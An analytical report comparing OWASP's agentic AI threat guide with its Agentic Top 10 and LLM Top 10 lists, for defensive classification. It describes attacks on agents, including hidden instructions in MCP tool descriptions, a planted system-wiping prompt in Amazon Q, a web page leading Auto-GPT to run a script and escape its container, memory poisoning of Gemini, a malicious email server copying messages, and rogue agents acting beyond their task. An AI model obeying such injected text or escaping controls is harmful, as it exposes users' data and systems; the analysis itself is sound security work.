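T14 covers people who exploit delegation, trust and dependencies between agents to gain privileges or disrupt the system's work. The agents they manipulate may all be working as designed, whereas T13 covers hostile or compromised agents inside the system.

The agentic list has no category for human attackers, but it covers much of what they do. The pairings below are inferred from the definitions.

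| T14 scenario | Agentic category |
|---|---|
| An attacker compromises the agents that control access and makes one falsely vouch for another. | ASI03, and ASI07 if the attacker forges messages |
| An attacker passes a request back and forth between agents until one grants it, assuming that another has checked it. | ASI03 |
| An attacker buries the agents in urgent tasks, and the security agents miss real threats. | None, although LLM10:2025 covers the overload |
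| A fraudster gets separate agents to approve an identity that would fail a check of the whole system. | None clearly |

Vendors' summaries of ASI03 link it to T14 more firmly than the short definition on Sotiropoulos's slide does. Astrix Security's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* lists delegated permissions and "agent-to-agent trust" among the things attackers exploit under ASI03. PointGuard AI gives two patterns that could have come from T14. In one, a powerful manager agent gives its full access to a worker with a narrow task. In the other, a low-privilege agent relays valid-looking instructions to a high-privilege agent, which carries them out. The high-privilege agent is a confused deputy, and the person behind the request never needs its privileges.

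Some attacks that resemble T14 now fall under tool misuse. In a hypothetical case from Bhavsar and colleagues, a customer's administrator tells a software company's agent that the contract has just been renewed and asks for an unlimited plan with 500 more seats. The agent checks only that the account exists, then makes the change. Another agent may then set up the licences and notify the customer's staff before anyone reviews the request.

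The post classifies this as ASI02 because the agent used a legitimate billing tool in an unintended way. Classifying it as T14 would shift the focus to the second agent, which accepted the first agent's work as proof that the order was genuine. Either code could lead to a good defence. Bhavsar and colleagues suggest that large changes should require a confirmation token from the billing system that the agent can't generate. The second agent could require the same token.

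OWASP also kept most of T14's countermeasures. For T14, it recommends restricting delegation, authenticating agents to one another, monitoring their behaviour and dividing tasks so that an attacker can't escalate privileges across the whole group. Sotiropoulos's summary for the agentic list includes mutual authentication, signed messages, segmentation of agents and credentials tied to a single workflow. The agentic list absorbed most of T14, but spread its contents across several categories.

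T14 was a poor candidate for a category because its name identifies the attacker and the target, but not what goes wrong. People are behind most goal hijacks, forged messages and poisoned memories, so a category for human attackers would have overlapped with most of the list. It would also have given companies little help in choosing a fix, which depends on whether the weakness was a loose permission or an unauthenticated message.

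The strongest argument for keeping it is the fraudster in the last row of the table. Each agent makes a narrow decision that looks acceptable, but the combined result is wrong. No agent inherits excessive permissions, and nobody has to forge a message between agents. In a T13 scenario with the same weakness, a rogue agent sends a fraudulent transaction through several low-privilege agents so that each approves only a fragment. ASI10 covers that version because the agent is rogue, but none of the ten categories describes the problem well if a person divides up the transaction instead.

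A company that tests its agents one at a time would miss this weakness, because each would pass. OWASP's playbook for T12, T13 and T14 has two measures that could help. One requires several agents to agree before a high-risk operation, but this works only if they see the whole request, not just their own fragments. The other flags when one agent refuses an action and a different agent later approves it. That would catch a fraudster who keeps trying agents until one approves, but not one whose fragments all pass the first time.

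## How did supply chain and inter-agent communication get their own categories?

None of the threat guide's original fifteen threats is about the supply chain, but the agentic list has a category for it, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04). The list's Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) covers more than its older counterpart in the guide, Agent Communication Poisoning (T12). On the day OWASP published the list, it also added two threats to the guide, Supply Chain Compromise (T17) and Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse (T16).

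### Why the first version had no supply chain threat

A program's supply chain is everything it depends on that other people made, such as code libraries, models and data, along with the sites that distribute them. An attacker who corrupts one popular component can reach everyone who installs it. LLM03:2025 already covered this risk for applications that run on language models.

In its agentic threat guide, OWASP wrote that agent frameworks exacerbate supply chain risk, but added that "we have not introduced a new threat or vulnerability", because LLM03:2025 already covered it. OWASP planned more research on how agents compound supply chain threats.

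OWASP also left RAG to the LLM list, but it numbered some other threats that overlap with that list. Resource Overload (T4) has a close counterpart in LLM10:2025, and Cascading Hallucination Attacks (T5) builds on LLM09:2025. OWASP gave both their own numbers because it could explain what agents added to the older risks, which it apparently couldn't yet do for the supply chain.

At least one other group gave supply chain attacks their own entry at about the same time. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, reproduces a draft list of agent risks that includes "Agent Supply Chain and Dependency Attacks". The draft came from Precize, a company whose taxonomy OWASP credits as a source for the guide, and its editor was Ken Huang, a core contributor to the guide. The draft's roadmap lists version 1.0 for January 2025, a month before the guide came out, and version 1.5 for May 2025, so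 the supply chain entry may be a later addition.

### From fifteen threats to seventeen

Slides from April 2025 confirm that the first version of the guide stopped at T15. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Part I*, Torkura (2025) presented T1 to T4 and said later parts would cover T5 to T15.

Version 1.1 still contains the old statement that OWASP introduced no supply chain threat, five pages before it defines T17, a supply chain threat. The statement almost certainly dates from version 1.0, since it stopped being true when OWASP added T17.

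T16 has a smaller inconsistency. OWASP's overview of the playbooks lists it under two of them, on tool execution and on authentication, but the introductions to those playbooks don't mention it. Some measures in the playbooks are clearly meant for T16, such as isolating an agent after a sudden spike in MCP tool calls. OWASP seems to have inserted the two threats without revising all the text around them.

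OWASP drew on the guide to make the agentic list, then "synchronised" the guide with the list, as Sotiropoulos and colleagues put it. OWASP's planned supply chain research may also have contributed to T17, but the shared release date suggests that the list prompted the change.

Version 1.1 is therefore poor evidence of where ASI04 came from. Its predecessor is LLM03:2025, and PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04* describes the category as an extension of that entry to agents.

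ASI04 and T17 don't match perfectly either. T17 includes components that are merely vulnerable or outdated, while Sotiropoulos's overview slide limits ASI04 to poisoned or impersonated components and unverified sources. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports a flaw in core MCP software, used by hundreds of thousands of developers, that let attackers run code remotely. Such a flaw can be an honest programming mistake, which T17 would cover but ASI04 would cover only on a broad reading.

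OWASP also classified one incident differently in the two documents. Its first example of T17 is an attack on Amazon's coding agent, Q. Someone planted a prompt in the agent's code repository that told the agent to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly published the prompt in an update, but the prompt failed to run as intended. The launch post for the list uses the same incident as an example of tool misuse (ASI02).

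### What an agent loads while it runs

Developers of ordinary software usually choose its components before release, so they can test the finished combination and list its parts in a software bill of materials (SBOM).

An agent can take on new components after its release. When it connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of tools and their descriptions. The agent's software shows these descriptions to the model, which uses them to decide which tools to call. If another company runs the server, it can change the tools or their descriptions at any time. Agents can also load prompts from outside sources and hand work to other companies' agents.

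*SOK*, a survey of attacks on agents' supply chains, describes this as a shift from "build-time artifacts to inference-time dependencies", meaning that the risk moves from parts developers assemble to parts the model relies on as it runs. PointGuard AI adds that a static SBOM tool can't catch poisoning at this stage. If a company checks all 40 components of an agent on Monday and the agent connects to a new server on Tuesday, Monday's record is out of date and nobody has tested the new combination.

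A tool's description can carry an attack by itself. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026), an essay that collects package-related scenarios from the agentic list, mentions a demonstration in which a malicious MCP tool's description contained hidden commands that made an assistant send out data from a private code repository. Ordinary software would display or ignore such a description, but a model may follow it as an instruction. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss the attack.

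An agent can also create a dangerous dependency by mistake. Models that write code sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register one of those names on a public site and upload malicious code under it. A developer might stop at the unfamiliar name, but if an agent installs the package, the code may run immediately with all the agent's permissions.

The essay presents most of these attacks as old problems that agents speed up by installing and running software before anyone checks it. Sotiropoulos's slides partly support this view. His overview of how threats have developed places supply chain risks under generative AI in general, but lists insecure protocols such as MCP and A2A among the new risks of agents. The strongest counterexample to the essay's view is the hidden instruction in a tool's description, which works only if a model reads and follows it.

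Some researchers use "supply chain" much more broadly. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026), a paper on runtime supply chains, points out that attackers can manipulate a model's data sources, memory or tool interfaces without compromising its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or the company's infrastructure. If these counted as supply chain attacks, ASI04 would absorb most of ASI06 (Memory & Context Poisoning) and much of ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack).

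*The Agent Incident Registry* applies ASI04 more narrowly, only when a component such as a plugin, package, model, dataset or update is hostile, compromised or tampered with. A malicious email that an agent reads once is not a component, so ASI04 doesn't cover it. A poisoned document store is harder to place because the registry counts datasets as components. ASI04 would fit if the company got the documents from a supplier, and ASI06 covers their effect on the agent regardless of who supplied them.

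### The Postmark server

The best-known case involves Postmark, a service for sending email. An attacker published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public site for JavaScript packages. The package posed as Postmark's own and let agents send email through the service. According to Help Net Security, fifteen versions were clean, which gave the package time to build a good reputation. The attacker then added one line of code that blind-copied every email to the attacker. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI04 Explained* dates the attack to September 2025 and says OWASP cites it in the agentic list.

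Nothing would have looked wrong to the agent. It asked the server to send an email, and the recipient got one. A log of the agent's tool calls would have shown only normal requests, because the copying happened inside the server.

Several of OWASP's recommended defences would have given limited protection. A security review of any of the first fifteen versions would have found no malicious code. Signing shows who published a package and that nobody has changed it since, but the attacker was the publisher. A sandbox might have kept the server from reaching other systems, but the server still needed to handle email.

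Pinning, which means staying on a specific version until someone approves an update, would have helped more. A company that pinned a clean version would have been safe until it upgraded. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* lists a stricter form of pinning among the controls for ASI04. The company stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the component's contents, which no longer matches if the contents change. The company still has to inspect the new version before accepting it, and pinning is harder when an outside company runs the server and the customer never holds a copy of the code.

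The case is better evidence that attackers target MCP than that agents face a new kind of supply chain attack. The attacker didn't have to manipulate the model, and an ordinary program that sent email through the same package would have leaked it too. LLM03:2025 would therefore cover the incident fairly well.

Zealynx calls ASI04 the entry on the list best supported by evidence and counts at least eight publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026 that fit it. The vendor chose the cases itself, but the claim is plausible because malicious packages are a long-established attack and investigators can examine their code afterwards.

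### From poisoned messages to insecure communication

In T12, attackers manipulate the communication between agents to spread false information, disrupt work or influence decisions. OWASP distinguishes it from data and model poisoning (LLM04:2025) because T12 concerns temporary, constantly changing data. In one scenario, an attacker plants misleading information that gradually steers a group of agents towards the wrong objective. In another, an attacker forges messages so that the agents appear to have reached a consensus.

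T16 is about the protocols that agents use to exchange requests, permissions and results. In one scenario, a malicious agent joins an A2A exchange in which the user is supposed to approve sensitive actions. The implementation doesn't check whether the user approved them, so the agent approves a data deletion itself.

OWASP grouped T12 with threats to multi-agent systems and T16 with threats to tools. A team with one agent and one MCP server can therefore skip T12 but still has to consider T16. Grouping T16 with tools makes sense because MCP connects agents to tools, although it fits poorly with the "Inter-Agent" in T16's name.

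ASI07 covers exchanges between agents that lack encryption, authentication or semantic validation. Semantic validation means checking whether a message's content makes sense, for example by rejecting a refund larger than the original purchase. T12 counts as widened because ASI07 covers both the attack T12 describes and the weaknesses that make it possible. T12 does not count as merged with T16, because OWASP introduced T16 and ASI07 together.

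### False content and faulty protocols

Agents can send each other false messages over a protocol that works perfectly. A weak protocol is a separate problem, because it can let even a true message do harm. Suppose an accounting agent orders a payment agent to pay a $500 invoice. In a replay attack, an attacker records the order and sends it nine more times. If the payment agent doesn't recognise the repeats, the company pays $5,000, although every copy contains exactly what the accounting agent wrote.

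*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* lists an anti-replay nonce among the controls for ASI07. The sender uses this number only once, so a payment agent can reject any order whose number it has already seen. The same list includes digital signatures, which let an agent check who wrote a message and whether anyone changed it.

Now suppose the accounting agent misreads the invoice and orders a payment of $5,000. The signature is valid, the number is new and the amount is in the right format, so the order passes these checks and the company overpays by $4,500. To catch the error, the company needs to check the order against the original invoice, which is a kind of semantic validation. For critical decisions, OWASP recommends under T12 that several agents agree, but this helps only if they don't all rely on the same false figure.

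The table applies the distinction to six cases. The codes are inferred from the definitions.

| Case | Is the content false? | Is the exchange insecure? | Threat in version 1.1 | Agentic category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker changes a message between two agents. | Yes | Yes | T12, and T16 if a protocol flaw allowed it | ASI07 |
| An attacker resends a genuine payment order. | No | Yes | T16 | ASI07 |
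| An attacker feeds one agent a false figure, and it passes the figure on through a secure connection. | Yes | No, apart from any missing check on content | T12 | ASI07 on a broad reading, ASI08 if the error spreads |
| A malicious agent skips the user's approval in an A2A exchange. | Yes, because it claims an approval that nobody gave | Yes | T16 | ASI07 |
| A tool in a shared registry has a misleading description, and an agent calls it. | Yes | No | T16 | ASI04 |
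| An attacker alters an MCP server's reply to an agent. | Yes | Yes | T16 | ASI04 or ASI07, but neither fits well |

T12 and T16 overlap because T12 already included some protocol flaws. In one T12 scenario, an attacker exploits weaknesses in agents' communication protocols to intercept, change or delay messages. T16 mainly adds the connection between agents and tools, including its consent steps and tool descriptions.

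The last row shows a small gap between the two categories. The server is not a hostile component, and because a server is normally not an agent, the message is not between agents. Sotiropoulos's definition of ASI04 mentions connections to MCP servers, which may be enough to include the case. Under the registry's rules, the case would fit neither category and would count as ASI01 if the altered reply redirected the agent.

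The third row depends on how much weight the analyst gives to semantic validation. *The Agent Incident Registry* counts an incident under ASI07 only if someone injects, spoofs, replays, intercepts or alters a message on its way between agents. It excludes false information that a trusted agent sends in good faith, so its ASI07 total leaves out some attacks that OWASP described under T12.

ASI07 also has weaker evidence behind it than ASI04. The launch post names no case for it or for three other categories, and the fake A2A agent in Sotiropoulos's slides is an illustration with no named victim. Few companies may yet have agents that exchange messages with unknown agents, and those that do may not keep good enough records to detect a forged message. OWASP probably included the category partly in anticipation, which is reasonable for a security list because it is easier to build authentication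 into a new protocol than to add it after thousands of agents depend on it.

### When the fake component is an agent

The fake A2A agent could fall under either category. Sotiropoulos uses it to illustrate ASI07 because the attacker intercepts messages meant for a real agent. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* compares it to an attack on a package site, with the discovery service where agents find each other as the package registry and the card describing an agent's abilities as the package's metadata. An attacker can exaggerate a fake agent's abilities on its card to attract sensitive requests, which would make it a supply chain problem.

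An analyst can usually choose between ASI04 and ASI07 by asking where the system went wrong. ASI04 applies if the system let in a hostile component by accepting an impostor as a new partner, and ASI07 applies if it chose the right partner but couldn't tell that partner's messages from an attacker's. Sotiropoulos's example involves both mistakes, since the agents accept a cloned descriptor and then send the impostor their coordination messages.

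The two codes lead to different fixes. For ASI04, the company removes the fake agent from the directory and checks who may register there. For ASI07, it requires both agents to prove their identities before they exchange anything. Encryption alone would not help, because it would only protect the messages on their way to the impostor.

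## Which entries of the LLM list carry over, and which stay behind?

Supply Chain (LLM03:2025) has a direct successor in ASI04, and ASI02 covers part of Unbounded Consumption (LLM10:2025). Prompt Injection, Data and Model Poisoning, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Misinformation each have a fairly clear successor among the agentic categories. Excessive Agency is spread over several categories. Sensitive Information Disclosure, Improper Output Handling and System Prompt Leakage have no category named after them.

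The table pairs each LLM entry with agentic categories by comparing their definitions, as the reconstructed table did for the T-codes. It uses the same five outcomes but applies them only to the comparison between the agentic list and the LLM list.

| 2025 entry | Closest agentic categories | Outcome | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 | Widened | Injections into applications that have no goal to hijack |
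| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | None, though ASI01 to ASI04 can all end in a leak | Without a category | Leaks that involve no attack and no tool |
| LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | ASI06, or ASI04 for a supplier's model or data | Merged | Corruption of a company's own training data |
| LLM05 Improper Output Handling | ASI05, if the output runs as code | Without a category | Harmful output that another program displays |
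| LLM06 Excessive Agency | ASI02, ASI03 and ASI10 | Without a category | Excess power that nobody has misused yet |
| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | None, though ASI03 covers leaked credentials | Without a category | Leaked instructions |
| LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | ASI06 | Merged | Extraction of documents from the store |
| LLM09 Misinformation | ASI09, or ASI08 if the error spreads | Widened | Errors that neither spread nor persuade a person |

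OWASP's own cross-references are looser than this. Adversa AI and PointGuard AI report that OWASP links ASI08 (Cascading Failures) to LLM01, LLM04 and LLM06, but those links concern ways a cascade starts or grows, and ASI08 is not a successor to any of the three.

### Prompt injection

ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) builds on LLM01 (Prompt Injection) because attackers usually change an agent's goal by planting text for it to read. An injection that only makes a chatbot write something offensive stays in the LLM list, since the chatbot has no task to abandon. Other injections seriously damage agents but fit another category better.

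Sotiropoulos's slides put three prompt injections under different agentic entries, depending on what the injected text made the agent do. LLM01 fits all three. In the ASI02 example, a tool accepts commands such as "clean old items", and an attacker's crafted input tricks the agent into treating valid records as old. The agent deletes them and emails the data out. In the ASI05 example, the open-source agent Auto-GPT visits a web page that tells it to download and run a script. It does so, and the attacker's commands then break out of the container meant to isolate them. In the ASI06 example, crafted text enters the long-term memory of Google's Gemini assistant, which still gives wrong answers weeks later.

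Sorting injections by their effects makes sense if nobody can prevent them reliably. Database programmers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, that language models have no equivalent, so every defence lowers the probability of an attack without bringing it to zero. In the same article, Steve Wilson recalled that the community once thought, wrongly, that developers could largely avoid prompt injection with enough care, as they could SQL injection. A company that expects some injections to succeed needs to know which part of its system let them do harm, and it can't learn that from a single code for all injections.

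In June 2026, Help Net Security reported that OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten agentic categories. The two vendors' codes show that ASI08 is one of them. The other five are hard to infer because injected text can contribute to more than six categories, so OWASP must have left out at least one. Sotiropoulos mentions crafted prompts or injected content when he explains seven categories: ASI01, ASI02, ASI05, ASI06, ASI08, ASI09 and ASI10. His example for ASI04 is similar, since the agent treats a tool's output as an instruction.

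OWASP cross-references six of the ten agentic entries to prompt injection (LLM01), but this doesn't mean that prompt injection causes 60% of agent incidents. An incident logged only as LLM01 could belong to any of the six, so an analyst converting the record has to find out what the agent did after the injection.

### Poisoned data and false statements

ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning) combines LLM04, on poisoned data, with LLM08, on RAG stores. Sotiropoulos gives a reason to see memory as the successor to training data. He says that the industry is moving towards adapting agents through memory instead of retraining the model, which brings "fine-tuning-style risks" into agents that are already in use. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.)

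A company that fine-tunes a support model on 10,000 old tickets can inspect them first, and an outsider would need some way to alter them. If the support agent instead saves lessons from its conversations, any customer who talks to it could plant something false.

The agentic list covers poisoning before release less fully. ASI04 applies when a supplier has corrupted a model or dataset. If an insider corrupts the company's own fine-tuning data, no category clearly applies until the agent misbehaves, and ASI10 would then cover the misbehaviour but not the tampering. LLM04 remains the better code for this kind of tampering.

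ASI06 also leaves out the half of LLM08 that covers extracting content from a RAG store. For LLM08, OWASP recommends databases that enforce each user's permissions, checks on incoming data, and monitoring for poisoning and for embedding inversion, in which someone reconstructs text from its numerical form. The checks on incoming data suit ASI06 well, but inversion requires no false content. SC Media describes a similar problem in systems that serve several customers, where an attacker may infer what is in another customer's documents even when the login controls work.

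Misinformation (LLM09) carries over most closely into ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the newer LLM list, OWASP framed the 2025 entry mainly as a problem of users trusting fluent answers too much. ASI09 keeps that subject and adds deliberate deception. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. This clearly fits LLM09, but it fits ASI09 only if that entry is read broadly enough to include cases without an attacker.

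### Where excessive agency went

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy as three main causes of excessive agency. Each corresponds to a different part of the agentic list.

If an agent's only job is to read invoices and report the totals, an email tool gives it too much functionality, and an attacker who gets it to email the invoices out has caused tool misuse (ASI02). A database account that can delete records gives it too many permissions, which is the subject of ASI03. Letting it pay invoices without asking anyone gives it too much autonomy. No category is mainly about excess autonomy, although an agent that starts paying invoices nobody asked it to pay could fall under ASI10.

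In its threat guide, OWASP had already related tool misuse to excessive agency and said that agents added new complexities. Splitting the excessive agency entry gives companies more specific advice, because removing a tool, narrowing an account's rights and adding an approval step are separate jobs that often belong to different teams.

The split makes it harder to classify a risk before something goes wrong. A reviewer can record LLM06 on the day an agent goes live because it describes a condition, but several of the agentic definitions describe what an agent or an attacker does, so the reviewer has to guess which misuse would follow. The advice carries over as "least agency", but an organisation that wants to record excessive agency itself still needs LLM06.

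### Why a leak is a category in one list and a result in the other

None of the ten agentic categories is about disclosure, but leaked data appears in several of them. Sotiropoulos includes data exfiltration in his short definitions of ASI01 and ASI02 and names it as the impact of his example for ASI04. His example for ASI03 ends with a private code repository becoming public.

The difference comes from what the two lists cover. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 LLM list distinguishes a model that is a component of an application from a model that is an actor, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. If a component only returns text, the leak is complete when the wrong person reads the answer. The developer can respond by controlling which data reaches the model and what it may repeat. Naming the category after the leak works well in this case because the fault leads directly to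 the leak.

With an agent, a leak is usually the last of several steps. Help Net Security describes researcher Simon Willison's rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta" of three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, a single injected prompt can redirect it to fetch private data and send it out. An agent that lacks any one of them can't complete that sequence. Meta based its "Agents Rule of Two" on this idea. Under that rule, an agent may have two of the properties without human approval but needs a person in the loop if it has all three.

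A customer file could therefore reach the same outsider in several ways. A hidden instruction in an email could change the agent's goal (ASI01), a leaked token could open the customer database (ASI03), or a tampered email plugin could copy every message to the plugin's author (ASI04). The company would need to filter untrusted text in the first case, revoke the token in the second and remove the plugin in the third. LLM02 would correctly classify all three leaks, so the code would not help the company choose the right fix.

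One good argument for keeping a disclosure category anyway is that a company often learns about a leak before it learns the cause. Help Net Security notes that NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, requires an early warning within 24 hours. By then a company may know only that customer data is on a public website, so it can classify the incident under LLM02 but not under any ASI code.

Some leaks also involve no attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, disclosure typically happens when users accidentally enter personal data or credentials into a model, which later reveals them in conversations. If a support agent reveals such data in an ordinary answer, nobody has hijacked its goal, and it has not misused a tool or acted on someone else's authority, so the case stays under LLM02.

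### Output handling and system prompts

Sotiropoulos's slides list several possible results of Improper Output Handling (LLM05), including remote code execution and cross-site scripting, in which the output contains a script that runs in someone's browser. ASI05 covers remote code execution. Cross-site scripting has no agentic category of its own, although ASI01 would apply if an attacker had changed the agent's goal to produce the script.

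A separate category for output handling would have been very broad, because an agent's request to call a tool is model output that another program acts on. Most cases of tool misuse could therefore count as improper output handling too. The narrower LLM entry remains useful for a chat window, web page or command-line terminal that displays what the model wrote.

System Prompt Leakage (LLM07) was partly a warning about other weaknesses. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and says that a leaked prompt can make other attacks easier. If the prompt contains a password, the serious failure is the leaked password, and ASI03 covers an agent that acts with credentials left in its context. Someone who learns only the prompt's instructions has gained information but has not yet used it.

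### Converting the codes to the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition of the LLM list came out nearly eight months after the agentic list, whose mapping matrix still uses the 2025 codes. According to Real Python, OWASP kept all ten categories, moved eight and renamed one. Every code from LLM03 to LLM10 therefore stands for a different risk in the 2026 edition than in the 2025 one.

| Entry | 2025 code | 2026 code | Change in rank |
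|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | None |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | None |
| Supply Chain | LLM03 | LLM04 | Down 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 | Down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | LLM10 | Down 5 |
| Excessive Agency | LLM06 | LLM03 | Up 3 |
| System Prompt Leakage, now Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07 | LLM08 | Down 1 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | LLM09 | Down 1 |
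| Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM07 | Up 2 |
| Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | LLM06 | Up 4 |

The vendors' codes for ASI08 are LLM01, LLM04 and LLM06, which become LLM01, LLM05 and LLM03 in the 2026 edition. A reader who looks up the old numbers in the new edition will find prompt injection, supply chain and unbounded consumption. All three could plausibly set off a cascade, so the reader would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

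Changing an entry's number isn't always enough, because OWASP also changed the scope of several entries. Invicti reports that Prompt Injection now covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and injections that persist in memory, which brings it closer to ASI06. Data and Model Poisoning now includes the subversion of fine-tuning. Improper Output Handling fell furthest in the list, but its scope grew to include programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's answer. An attacker who gets a model to write a web address containing stolen data can use such a program to send the data out.

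Invicti says an appendix in the new edition maps its ten risks to nine frameworks, including the agentic list, and states which version of each framework it used. Companies that already work with the 2026 codes can use that appendix, but anyone reading the agentic list's matrix has to convert its LLM codes first.

### From system prompt to hidden context

OWASP renamed LLM07 because the system prompt is only part of the context that a model reads but users don't see. According to SC Media, this hidden context can also include developer instructions, policy information and tool schemas, which describe what each tool does and which inputs it accepts. Invicti also lists policy text that a RAG system retrieves.

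The change matters more for agents than for simple chatbots, which may have no tools to describe. If a shop's agent reveals that its refund tool has an optional setting for skipping the usual limit, a customer knows what to ask for. Invicti says that the 2026 entry treats exposure as amplifying other risks, with a severity that ranges from informational to critical. Leaked instructions help an attacker write a better injection, and leaked tool schemas make excessive agency easier to exploit.

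SecureFlag, which trains programmers in security, says the real risk is the flaws that a leaked system prompt reveals, such as embedded credentials or an application that relies on the model to enforce its rules. On that view, the agentic list loses little by having no category for system prompt leaks. A credential in an agent's context is an ASI03 problem whether or not anyone has seen it.

### How OWASP weighed votes against incidents

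Practitioners' votes decided the order of earlier editions. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. ReversingLabs reports that the project built classifiers to read them and found enough detail to sort 6,639 (86%). The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leaders explained that with a larger share, one noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They said a quarter was enough to move an entry when the two sources disagreed widely.

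Practitioners' rankings differed most from the incident record on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. They placed misinformation near the bottom, though it ranked near the top in the incident record. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, which Invicti thinks is "probably still conservative".

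OWASP probably didn't calculate the ranking by averaging each entry's places in the vote and the incident data. Prompt injection came first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, so its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure came second overall, and Invicti says that the vote and the data fully agreed about it. If that means it was second in both, its average would be 2, and it would have ranked above prompt injection. A calculation based on shares of the vote could explain the actual order if prompt injection had a large enough lead.

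OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injections to a "defense effect". Teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation if classifiers record incidents by their result. An injection that makes an assistant leak a customer's records is both a prompt injection and a disclosure, and a classifier that has to choose one could easily choose disclosure. Sorting incidents this way would lower the prompt injection count even if defences had no effect, and would inflate categories that describe outcomes, including disclosure and misinformation.

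### Why excessive agency and unbounded consumption rose

Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who sits on the agentic list's review board, says in OWASP's press release that it is the risk on which expert opinion and recorded incidents match most clearly. Invicti repeats this but says the same of Sensitive Information Disclosure. Either way, both the vote and recorded incidents support the rise.

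The usual explanation is that companies now use language models differently. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that by 2026 it had become normal to use agents that have memory and file access and work in several steps. An unnecessary permission does more damage when a model can act on it.

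Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He argues that a system needs enough agency to repair its own security gaps, and that limiting agency leaves it less capable and less secure. This is a fair warning against removing permissions indiscriminately, but OWASP's entry concerns power beyond what the job requires. An agent that repairs code needs permission to change that code, but that doesn't mean it needs permission to read the payroll.

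Excessive Agency now ranks near the top of a list about models as components, although it is mostly about what happens when models act. OWASP therefore refers readers of the entry to the agentic list for cases where the model acts. It does the same for Unbounded Consumption.

Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth to sixth, climbing more places than any other entry. Invicti says OWASP shifted the focus from taking a service down to cost asymmetry, in which an attacker can spend almost nothing and make the victim pay for expensive computing. Models that reason at length before answering, requests with images or audio, and chains of connected tools all raise the cost of processing a single input.

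Limiting the number of requests does little against this, since one request may be enough. According to Invicti, OWASP now also recommends spending caps and cost controls that count tokens. Those would stop a model that reasons endlessly without calling a tool, which is the part of resource overload that ASI02 leaves out.

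## What organising logic does the consolidation show, and do its boundaries hold?

In the threat guide's decision path, OWASP sorts threats using six questions about an agent's reasoning, stored memory, tools, identity checks, contact with people, and other agents. A developer can answer them from a design document before the agent runs. No single question of that kind produces the ten agentic categories. Some categories describe where an attack enters, and others describe what it changes or the harm that results. The pairings below are inferred from the definitions.

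| Category | What it describes | Closest question in the decision path |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | The part of the agent that an attacker changes | Own reasoning |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The harmful act | Tools |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The authority behind the act | Tools and identity |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Where the corruption gets in | Tools |
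| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The harmful act | Tools |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | The part of the agent that an attacker changes | Memory |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Where the corruption gets in | Other agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | How far the harm spreads | None, though T5 sits under memory |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Who takes the harmful step | Contact with people |
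| ASI10 Rogue Agents | How the agent behaves afterwards | Own reasoning and other agents |

The categories in the table correspond roughly to stages of an attack. The attack enters through a bad component or a forged message and changes the agent's goal or memory. The agent then acts, and the harm spreads or a person completes it. OWASP doesn't number the categories in that order, but the order helps explain why one attack so often gets several codes.

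The decision path also places some threats awkwardly. OWASP puts T8 (Repudiation & Untraceability) in the group for agents that work out their own steps, so a team whose agent follows a fixed script would skip it, although a scripted agent can keep poor records too.

### Four explanations for what OWASP kept and dropped

In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the agentic list as a response to incidents, while on the list's page OWASP describes it as a distillation of earlier guidance. Neither account explains why OWASP merged some threats and dropped others. Four rules could explain these choices, and each fits some of them.

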